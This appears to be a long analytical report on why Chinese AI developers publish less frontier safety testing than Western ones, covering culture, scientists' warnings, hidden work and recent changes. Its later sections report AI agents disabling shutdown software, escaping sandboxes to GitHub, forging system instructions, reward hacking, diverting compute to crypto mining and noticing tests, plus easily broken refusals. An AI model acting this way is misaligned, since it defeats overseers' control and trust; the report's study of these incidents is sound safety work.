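The results from Southeast Asia are evidence against the religious explanation. In Indonesia, 76% of respondents were excited about AI, and in Malaysia 71% were. Most people in both countries are Muslim, and Islam teaches that the world will end in a last judgement, so this belief evidently doesn't make a country pessimistic about AI. Recent economic growth better explains the excitement these countries share with China.

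Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* questions whether the Chinese answers show optimism. People may call AI beneficial because it helps them or because they fear falling behind without it, and most polls can't distinguish these reasons. The essay traces this fear to the market reforms of the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs, and many Chinese people concluded that the only safe response to change was to move with it early. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. In early 2026, thousands of people queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw for them, despite government warnings about its security.

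This explanation is also cultural, but it is based on fear rather than the calm that Song describes. It connects more plausibly to what companies do, because Chan thinks that workers, companies and policymakers all share the fear of falling behind. A start-up that believes it is about to miss its last chance won't stop for a month of biology tests. However, American opponents of regulation also warn that slowing down would let China win, so this fear is not unique to China.

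The state also influences Chinese opinion of AI. The Star reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media compared taxi drivers' job worries to the Luddite movement. China also has no independent unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. If the government loosened these controls, Chinese opinion might look different within a few years, even if Chinese philosophy stayed the same.

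Public opinion, even when measured perfectly, is a poor guide to the views of the people who build AI. Stanford HAI cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 73% of American AI experts, but only 23% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. These more optimistic experts work in the country that produces most of the published frontier-safety work, so optimism about AI doesn't prevent people from testing it for dangers.

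### Old philosophies and present conduct

Song's argument holds only if the traditions she describes influence Chinese developers, and there isn't much sign that they do. She concedes that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. Labenz asked repeatedly about a distinctively Chinese approach to alignment, perhaps a Confucian counterpart to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and found none. The Chinese papers he read closely resembled Western ones. They included a benchmark for deception similar to Apollo Research's work and a paper from Shanghai AI Lab that cites a Western research agenda in its opening paragraph. Alignment research is where one would most expect to find Confucian or Daoist ideas if they influenced how Chinese developers handle AI risk.

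At a Berggruen Institute event described in the institute's *AI Narratives*, a Professor Zhang argued that philosophers' disdain for technology had not stopped invention under successive Chinese dynasties. Song herself summed up his point by saying that the philosophies of ancient China did not seem to inhibit its technologies. By the same reasoning, philosophers' calm about machines need not stop a company from testing them.

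The traditions also disagree with one another. *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, in a passage excerpted in Big Think (2025), responds to Song that some early thinkers of the schools she cites criticized machines. The *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns against "clever machines", while the Mohists, a rival school, defended the making of new things. According to the book's introduction, Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, more than 2,000 years ago stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds made people worry about destruction beyond human control.

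Chinese thought is varied enough that a writer can find an ancient source for almost any claim about China and AI. Song cites Confucianism to explain calm about AI, but also reports that Confucian scholars are the most alarmed. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) predicts that Confucian teamwork and discipline will let East Asia deploy superintelligent systems with more rigour than the individualistic West. Confucianism fits calm, alarm and rigour equally well, so it can't be used to predict how many biology tests Alibaba will run. The Big Think extract adds that claims of a natural sympathy between Chinese thought and AI can serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

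Many Chinese thinkers fear risks that Song's account suggests they would not. Zhao Tingyang, an influential philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Jeffrey Ding translated for ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China*. The computer scientist Andrew Yao has signed international warnings alongside Western colleagues and, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI. In 2015, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote an article about machines that might surpass the human brain, ending it with a line from Alan Turing in Classical Chinese. He later signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

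Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which describes Huang's views, argues that people everywhere feel anxious when the world changes in ways they can't control. Ordinary Chinese readers also follow the Western debate. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI, the WeChat account AI Era summarized it faithfully and sympathetically, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*.

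Timing is another problem for the cultural explanation. Chinese and American traditions had differed for centuries, but no company anywhere had a frontier safety framework before September 2023. If the difference had no effect until there was something dangerous to react to, as a defender could argue, Chinese behaviour should have stayed much the same since then. But the monthly number of Chinese safety papers has risen more than tenfold since 2023, and Z.ai and Moonshot both became more cautious about cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026. Attitudes can also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 9 points in China, 10 in France and 12 in Germany.

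National culture also can't explain why xAI's safeguards are so much weaker than Anthropic's. Nor can it explain why Mistral ranks below the Chinese companies, even though Western Europeans are about as unexcited by AI as Americans (38% against 33%). Xu warns against treating China's vision of AI as a "static monolith". In 2024, for example, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars and wrote that their trade was "on the brink of extinction".

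### What culture may still explain

Engineering pragmatism holds up better against these objections than the other cultural explanations. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks of AI and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". A developer who distrusts speculation will put demonstrated problems first, which fits Moonshot's recent caution about cyberattacks and the companies' weak record on biology. But if Labenz is right about Meta's reasoning in its Llama years, American engineers have thought this way too. The habit may come from engineering rather than from Chinese culture, and may be more common in Chinese companies because fewer people there came to AI from philosophy or activism.

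Expectations about who should speak for the future may also matter. In *Mandate of AI*, the technology writer Afra Wang argues that the industry defines the future in Silicon Valley, while the state does so in China. This is a broader form of the division-of-labour hypothesis, and it may be part of what the professor meant when he called *AI 2027* too political. The explanation depends much more on China's present political system than on Confucian tradition.

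Trust in the government could have a similar effect. Some Chinese parents told reporters that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government wouldn't permit harmful ones. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the Ipsos survey that Stanford HAI cites. An American company that wants the public's confidence has a reason to publish its own safety results. A Chinese company can point to its official registration instead, even though registration is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

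## Why scientists' warnings have had little hold on companies

Several of China's most respected AI scientists have warned that AI could escape human control or cause mass destruction in the wrong hands. They advise the government, run large laboratories and share conference stages with company founders. Even so, Chinese companies have published little of the testing these scientists call for. If this is because worried scientists have no say in what companies release, then companies with such scientists in senior posts should be doing noticeably more.

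### Warnings from Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhang, Huang and Zhou

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has given the bluntest warnings. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

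Xue Lan, the Tsinghua governance scholar, chaired the government advisory committee that published ethical norms in 2021, including one that AI should always remain under human control. In May 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. In 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the UN Security Council on possible extinction risks and signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025.

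Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has written about the subject the longest. In a 2015 article he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it might turn out to be a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Logogram finds the paper confused in places. For example, the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph. Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, but by mid-2025 he preferred strengthening defences against AI to weakening AI itself.

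Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab has tried hardest to give developers a rule they could follow. At the July 2024 conference he presented his "45-degree law", under which safety should rise in step with capability. He also proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines that AI should not cross. The paper behind the law sorts safety methods into three layers. The lowest layer uses methods such as fine-tuning to align a model approximately with what people want. The middle layer lets people intervene in how the model works, and the top layer has the model reflect on its own values and the likely results of its actions.

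Logogram thinks the paper mostly suggests areas of research rather than a detailed plan. Developers also have no agreed scale for comparing safety with capability, so a company could appear to follow the law by choosing tests that make the two seem to rise together. Shanghai AI Lab has done more to fix this than anyone else in China. In July 2025 it released the framework it wrote with Concordia AI and a technical report that checked 18 leading models for warning signs, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication.

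Huang and Zhou, at least, are unlikely to be giving their warnings to impress foreigners. Most of the statements Logogram cites from them are in Chinese, many come from speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted the statements in foreign media. Some Chinese experts may speak up partly to be seen as far-sighted members of a global elite, but Zhou's laboratory does a good deal of the work he recommends.

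### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao is also one of the main organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since 2023. At an October 2023 meeting in Oxford, participants signed a statement calling for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the signatories of the resulting Shanghai Consensus included Yao, Xue, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked frontier developers to give assurance that their systems are safe, and called for red lines that outsiders can verify and for research on systems that are safe by design. They also said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency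 to undermine their creators' attempts to control them, whereas earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future.

Only one of the Chinese signatories Concordia AI names, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo, came from a company. The others could study the problem or advise officials, but they couldn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

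The association grew out of the same circle. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and some Chinese participants in international discussions wanted a Chinese counterpart. Several of them said so publicly at BAAI's conference in June 2024. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites that claimed to represent it.

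The government avoided choosing between Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT by backing a network that included all four. This association debuted at an event alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its best-known figures are Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced it but isn't listed on its website. Its address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. In July 2025 an official from the state economic planner publicly confirmed for the first time that the institutions had founded it with government support.

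Singer and colleagues describe the main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association as representing China abroad. Its website was only in English when they wrote, and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. The association doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. A national institute that tested models and could demand changes would have slowed the companies Beijing was counting on for economic growth. Creating one would also have meant choosing between Beijing and Shanghai for its leadership and finding a budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

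The association has tried to reach companies through the Chinese safety commitments, and it promoted an updated version of them at the 2025 conference. The commitments' website summarises 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to show much about what any particular company does.

Also, not all of the association's founders want companies to stop publishing their models' weights, the practice that most worries Western safety researchers. When Fu announced the association, she defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes problems easier to find.

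### What company leaders have said and done

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seldom appears in public. When six well-known Hangzhou technology companies shared a stage in Wuzhen in November 2025, he was the only founder absent, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). He sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, in his place. Gizmodo's *I view the impact it could have on society negatively* reports that Chen was very positive about the technology itself but expected it to affect society badly. According to Digitimes, Chen also said that AI companies would eventually have to become "protectors" of the social order, but that a slowdown was unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it".

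DeepSeek's founder, Liang, told investors in the summer of 2026 that the company puts AGI ahead of profit and would probably keep its best models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Under the risk policy DeepSeek published in December, however, it would keep the weights of a model at the global frontier private unless it could show a safety margin.

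Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has made safety part of the company's research plan. In an internal letter in July 2026, he announced a plan to put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four priorities in the plan: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its decisions, as a major direction for safety research.

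Two of those priorities conflict. A model that fully trains itself would come close to the self-improving AI that Xue has warned against, though Tang may mean something narrower, such as models that generate their own practice problems. Even so, a company could adopt the scientists' vocabulary while pursuing the development they fear most.

Z.ai's conduct a month later was more encouraging. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws so that their maintainers could fix them. However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people altered the model once the weights were public. The delay gives defenders a two-week head start, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic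 require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the companies' most capable hacking models.

Moonshot's record under its founder, Yang Zhilin, is mixed: the company was slow to answer Mindgard's warnings but later curbed Kimi's hacking skills.

### Why the warnings don't reach release decisions

The simplest explanation is that scientists have no authority over companies. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, in which companies, universities and safety groups know most about frontier risks but only governments can make policy. Shanghai AI Lab can test any model whose weights are public and publish the results, but it can't make the developer delay a release.

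Zhou is a partial exception because he also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, which can turn his ideas into standards. His four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. They may well want to spend the group's time on data leaks and fraud rather than on models that deceive their testers.

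The scientists have better access to political leaders than to companies. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control. But influence through the state is slow. Even if Zheng's briefing contributed to the government's policy on agents, that policy appeared 13 months later, and Z.ai recently released six versions of its main model in less time than that.

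Political caution probably weakens the warnings too. Logogram notes that experts generally avoid statements that conflict with Party guidelines. A professor takes much less risk by saying that AI might eliminate humanity than by saying that DeepSeek, whose founder met Xi Jinping in February 2025, released V3.2 without publishing any safety tests. The scientists' best-known statements are about AI in general, so no company has to respond to them.

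Universities and companies also reward different work. A professor can build a career on a new test for deception, while an engineer at a start-up is more likely to gain from making a model cheaper or better. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Sixth Tone found many Chinese companies more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with having the most powerful models. But commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because BAAI isn't a company and has still produced little safety research. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but Logogram points out that BAAI doesn't divide its own resources that way. Shanghai AI Lab, which is also state-backed and led by a worried scientist, has done far more safety research.

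Pressure from investors explains less than one might expect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan the company raised in 2026, according to an article translated by Sinocism (2026). A state AI fund contributed 1 billion, enough for about 0.25% of the company at the reported valuation. Liang also kept full voting control, so few founders are freer to spend money on safety. Z.ai answers to shareholders in Hong Kong, yet it has taken more visible safety steps than DeepSeek for most of the past two years.

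The companies have scientists too. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua founded Z.ai in 2019. Liang spends his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher, according to an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. These founders can follow the technical arguments about loss of control as well as Yao can. But they started their companies to build advanced AI, and most of the companies seem to lack a senior person whose main job is to worry about what it could do.

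The few known worried insiders provide a rough test of this explanation. Digitimes reports that Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter with Yao, Hinton and Bengio in October 2025 that called for a pause in developing superintelligence. Z.ai fits the explanation fairly well, because its leaders have voiced concern and it has done more than most of its Chinese competitors, though it failed to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. StepFun doesn't fit as well, because more than a year after Zhu signed the Shanghai Consensus, SemiAnalysis found that the company, like the other major Chinese developers, still hadn't published a full set of dangerous-capability tests.

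### Hinton, Bengio and the Western companies

Western scientists haven't always persuaded companies to act either. Bengio and Huang both signed the 2023 pause letter, but no leading developer paused. Huang claimed in mid-2025 that the letter was the reason GPT-5 hadn't appeared yet, but Logogram considers this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but three years later the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were still easy to break.

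A scientist who advises a company does not always influence it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, signed the Shanghai Consensus alongside Zhu, but xAI still released Grok 4.5 with safeguards that were even cheaper to break than Gemini's. Meta's best-known scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the fears of extinction held by Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared a Turing Award. He was the company's chief AI scientist during its Llama years.

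Scientists' warnings influenced companies most where people who shared Hinton's and Bengio's worries controlled the company or held senior posts. Anthropic's founders already shared these worries and hired staff who agreed with them. OpenAI had safety researchers who could argue against a launch internally or resign in public. Evaluators such as METR could then turn a general worry into a test that engineers could run before a release.

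Western companies are also more closely involved than Chinese ones in the scientists' international work. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a 14-member steering committee. One member, Chris Meserole, represents the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. None of the five members from Chinese institutions (Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou and Brian Tse of Concordia AI) works for a company that builds commercial models.

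The difference could shrink quickly, because a Chinese founder with full control can change course without anyone else's agreement. DeepSeek's new policy requires explicit approval before the company releases a model that matches the best open-weight ones. Safety at DeepSeek will depend on Liang's judgement if he gives that approval alone, but if a safety team can refuse it, researchers there will be able to block releases, which Yao and Xue have never been able to do.

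## Safety work that outsiders do not see

Researchers at Chinese companies may do more safety work than outsiders see. Some of it may appear only in Chinese, or in English papers that few foreigners read. Companies also keep some work private and report some only to the government. But American companies don't publish everything either, so the gap between Chinese and American companies is smaller than it looks only if the Chinese ones keep more work private.

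### Work published only in Chinese

Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, and Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, attended the ceremony in Beijing. Speakers said they wanted the hub to become like Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers from different organisations work side by side. According to the podcast, the speakers counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and hoped to send students abroad and bring foreign residents to Beijing. The podcast's staff searched for English-language coverage of the launch and found none. Tsinghua included the launch in its Chinese-language news on 21 July.

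The hub may eventually train people whom companies hire, but it has no say over what Alibaba or Moonshot releases. Much other Chinese-language material also comes from people with no say over releases. On 30 September, for example, Zeng Yi wrote in *Study Times*, a Communist Party newspaper for officials, that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. Colville, who summarised the article in English, thinks many of its ideas will be new to the newspaper's readers. The article is evidence of concern in China, but not of testing by companies.

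The think tank CAICT tests companies' models and publishes the results in Chinese. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which it did not name, produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it.

Counting CAICT's work would barely change the disclosure figures. If SemiAnalysis had credited companies with all 15 coding models that CAICT graded in July 2025, the share of releases with published results would have risen from 3.6% to at most 5.4%. Language is also a poor excuse for the companies' limited disclosure, because they usually write their technical reports in English.

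### Papers that few outsiders read

The Cognitive Revolution puts the number of Chinese safety papers in Concordia AI's database at a couple a month in 2023 and 50–60 a month by mid-2026. The first figure is probably slightly too low. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of six a month from about April to October 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Starting from six, the increase is still eightfold to tenfold.

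For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI included preprints and papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. The count therefore left out safety work on smaller models. The topics included alignment, resistance to attacks, dangerous-capability evaluations and interpretability, but also watermarks and deepfake detection, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The number of papers on frontier safety in the narrower sense is thus lower than the headline count.

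Companies probably write only a minority of these papers. Concordia AI doesn't appear to have published the companies' exact share, but its list of leading research groups gives a rough idea. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three papers. By July 2026 the list had grown to 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. The other eight almost certainly include Shanghai AI Lab, which accounts for about one paper in ten according to ChinaTalk. That would leave at most seven company groups.

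The 2024 list included ByteDance's responsible-AI team. The Center for AI Safety named one of the team's papers, on making a language model "unlearn" information, one of the best safety papers of 2023. But the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant safety work were in the United States, so their work is weak evidence about the company's staff in China. Tencent's WeChat AI researchers worked with Peking University on backdoors, hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave.

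The companies' technical papers contain more about misaligned agents than their safety disclosures suggest. Colville found reports of reward hacking in all of them, as well as more specific admissions. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported that agents used the network access in their sandboxes, the closed environments for training and testing, to look for answers outside.

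Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming. It reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub even though the company had denied it access through other channels, and that the model tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. In late September, the Alibaba division that builds Qwen compared its latest model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

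Other companies were more selective about what they reported. MiniMax wrote about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but not about whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes. Moonshot didn't mention sandbox escapes either, but when an outside tester, Frontier Security, ran Kimi K3 in a misconfigured sandbox in August, the model went straight to GitHub.

These admissions are hard to find. According to the AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, a second-hand account of a Reuters investigation, reporters reviewed more than 200 papers and technical documents and found at least 20 studies of deceptive or evasive agents. In one case, an Alibaba-linked agent called ROME connected to an external machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity.

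Chinese companies follow American work more closely than Americans follow theirs. One large Chinese company receives a daily AI-written report on the American safety debate, and Labenz knows of little comparable in the United States. The report shows that the company's staff are well informed, but it isn't evidence that they run safety tests.

Reading the Chinese papers carefully would probably close much of the apparent gap in published work on reward hacking and misbehaving agents. The gap in work on biological misuse would shrink little, because finding that an agent cheats on a coding task doesn't show whether the same model can help someone make a pathogen.

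### What companies keep private

Other companies besides DeepSeek also describe their safety work in general terms without publishing detailed results. Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations, and Alibaba lists human oversight among its principles, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. In 2025 Alibaba also published a report on its alignment measures, red-teaming and content screening, AI Safety in China reported.

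Such descriptions are probably true. Arab48 reports that DeepSeek also says it uses specialised training data to bring its models closer to human values, which is hard to do without some testing. But a company could truthfully make all these statements if it tested mainly for banned political content, fraud and insults.

New rules should lead to more unpublished safety work. AI Safety in China reported that in April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions told companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review their projects. A committee could check whether a model helps with weapons, or it could look only at privacy and approve everything else. Outsiders couldn't tell which it had done unless the company published the review.

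At an event around Shanghai's AI conference, Labenz also saw a talk about models that divide their work among many specialised components, or "experts". The researchers proposed concentrating dangerous abilities in certain experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. The podcast's staff searched online in English and Chinese but found no paper on the proposal. The idea closely resembles a method that the American company AE Studio published with Anthropic in July 2026. Labenz doesn't name the speaker, so the work may have come from a university rather than a company.

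Private testing could in principle explain the failing grades that all three Chinese companies received for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index. No other kind of unseen work could explain so much of the gap, but private testing also has the weakest direct evidence.

### What companies report to the state

Chinese regulators know more about the companies than the public does. Labenz says companies deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China weekly and sometimes daily. However, the official registry of AI services contains less about frontier models than this contact might suggest. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 filings and found that they record families of models, not individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share an entry. Internal models and unreleased research don't appear because they need no approval.

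A filing doesn't show that a company has its own safety staff. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes online vendors that promise to help companies through the filing process, though the large developers may need them less.

Colville notes that China's 2025 cybersecurity-incident measures require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but, as in the United States, not to the public. The two countries differ in how else the public might find out. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI published its own account. Colville thinks a victim in China would be a less reliable source. Many Chinese developers also have no whistleblower policy.

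Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks China might handle a major AI incident as it handled COVID-19. She expects it to withhold information about what happened, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. If she is right, the lack of public reports about escaped Chinese AI agents is weaker evidence of safety than a similar lack would be in America. But Colville says that outside evaluators have not found such an escape either.

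Z.ai's withdrawn list of software vulnerabilities is the clearest example of work that moved out of public view. Z.ai may be finding as many flaws as before, but outsiders can no longer follow its results in one place or easily use them to judge the model's hacking skill.

Reports to the state could therefore explain much of the missing public information about incidents and some of what is missing about cyber capabilities. These reports probably include few tests for biological misuse or deception, because no binding rule requires them. Officials also seem to have prepared little for such risks. A standards body's guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

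### Traces in released models

Outsiders can check some private safety work by testing the finished model. If a company worked hard to stop its model from helping with weapons, the model should refuse more requests, resist attacks better or lack some dangerous knowledge. But GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber and biology tasks, and FAR.AI easily bypassed the refusals of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

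These results don't prove that the companies skipped the tests. A company might find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, in which case the tests would protect nobody. It might also conclude that its model is too weak to need safeguards, though that is hard to believe of GLM-5.2, which was not far behind the much stricter Claude Opus 4.7 on SaferAI's tasks.

Counting hidden work on misuse would therefore narrow the gap in safeguards very little. The main exception is work on a company's own service, such as Moonshot's filter, which testers miss when they run the model's weights elsewhere.

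Alignment research is much easier to miss. A team could spend a year studying why models deceive people without changing any product. A company can also limit its agents' permissions, record what they do and set off an alarm when they misbehave. Someone who tested only the model would not see the security systems that stopped ROME. China's draft cybercrime law, which would require monitoring for the bulk generation of malicious code, could add more controls of this kind.

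Successful alignment work, however, should change how a model behaves. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 systems in tests of blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when testers told it to allow the shutdown.

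Something DeepSeek did between versions probably caused the improvement. Fangcun's tests can't show what it was, and the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave less well in ordinary use. Still, DeepSeek would be unlikely to get these results without having done some useful alignment work, whatever it has published.

In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. Chinese companies often publish their weights, so it is hard for them to claim that they have strong safeguards against misuse that outsiders can't see. Published weights don't help outsiders judge how these companies control agents on their own networks. Hidden work there could close much of the gap with Western developers, or almost none of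 it.

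## Whether the gap has narrowed since 2024

Most of the visible safety steps by Chinese developers date from August to December 2026. They narrowed the gap somewhat on cyberattacks and misbehaving agents, but hardly at all on biological weapons. Their lasting value depends on whether the companies repeat them. A company can state an intention, act once on a single model, or adopt a practice that it applies to every new model.

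### Shanghai AI Lab's tests and DeepSeek's *Nature* paper

In 2024 Chinese companies mainly signed commitments, including domestic ones that December. Shanghai AI Lab went further in July 2025, publishing its risk framework with Concordia AI and testing 18 Chinese and Western models for the dangers the framework covers. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, the results resembled those of Western researchers. The best models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. They could exploit simple software flaws, but none could carry out a complete cyberattack.

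A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also tested remedies. One cut models' scores for shifting opinions by up to 62% without making them less capable. Reducing the share of misaligned examples in the training data made models only slightly more honest, and reminding agents of safety rules gave only superficial protection. The lab and Concordia AI then published a second version of the framework in July 2026. This is a regular practice, but the lab can't delay the companies' releases.

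DeepSeek published its safety report on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model's weights. The results could inform people already using R1, but they came too late to affect the release. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, less than three months later, contained no safety tests, so the company had not made publishing them a regular practice.

### From GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

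Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected partners tested the model. It had good reason to be careful, since Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai describes these cyber skills as "emergent", according to SemiAnalysis, but Axios says the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, which would mean it partly chose to create the danger. Both accounts could be true if the training worked better than Z.ai expected.

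Z.ai handled the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company let the public use the model under the codename Ox Alpha and then released the weights. Z.ai may have judged this model less dangerous, but the staged release of GLM-5.3 remains an isolated case until the company does the same with another flagship.

In September, DeepSeek described DSec, the sandbox system it uses to train and test agents. 科学网's *DeepSeek最新智能体论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, says DSec runs about three million sandboxes a day. At that volume, something an agent does once in 100,000 runs would happen about 30 times a day. DeepSeek tightened its access controls after catching agents cheating and forging requests in training, according to The AZB.

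These controls are part of DeepSeek's production system, so they are a standing practice. DeepSeek would probably want them even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk, because an agent that cheats in training learns the wrong skills. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) presents the problem as how to stop models from taking shortcuts.

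Fangcun AI's tests in October are some evidence that DeepSeek's models had improved too. The state newspaper Global Times reports that version 4.1 matched or nearly matched leading closed models in several areas, though it sometimes prioritized finishing a task over its operators' restrictions. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argued that alignment during training is therefore not enough and that operators also need to monitor running models. Fangcun ran these tests, so they don't show that DeepSeek has adopted any regular testing of its own.

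ByteDance's new AI data and safety department looks less significant given its duties. According to TechNode, it ranks alongside the company's main AI and video divisions, but nearly all its listed duties involve finding, generating, cleaning or evaluating data. It grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department could filter dangerous biology out of training data, but TechNode doesn't list that among its duties.

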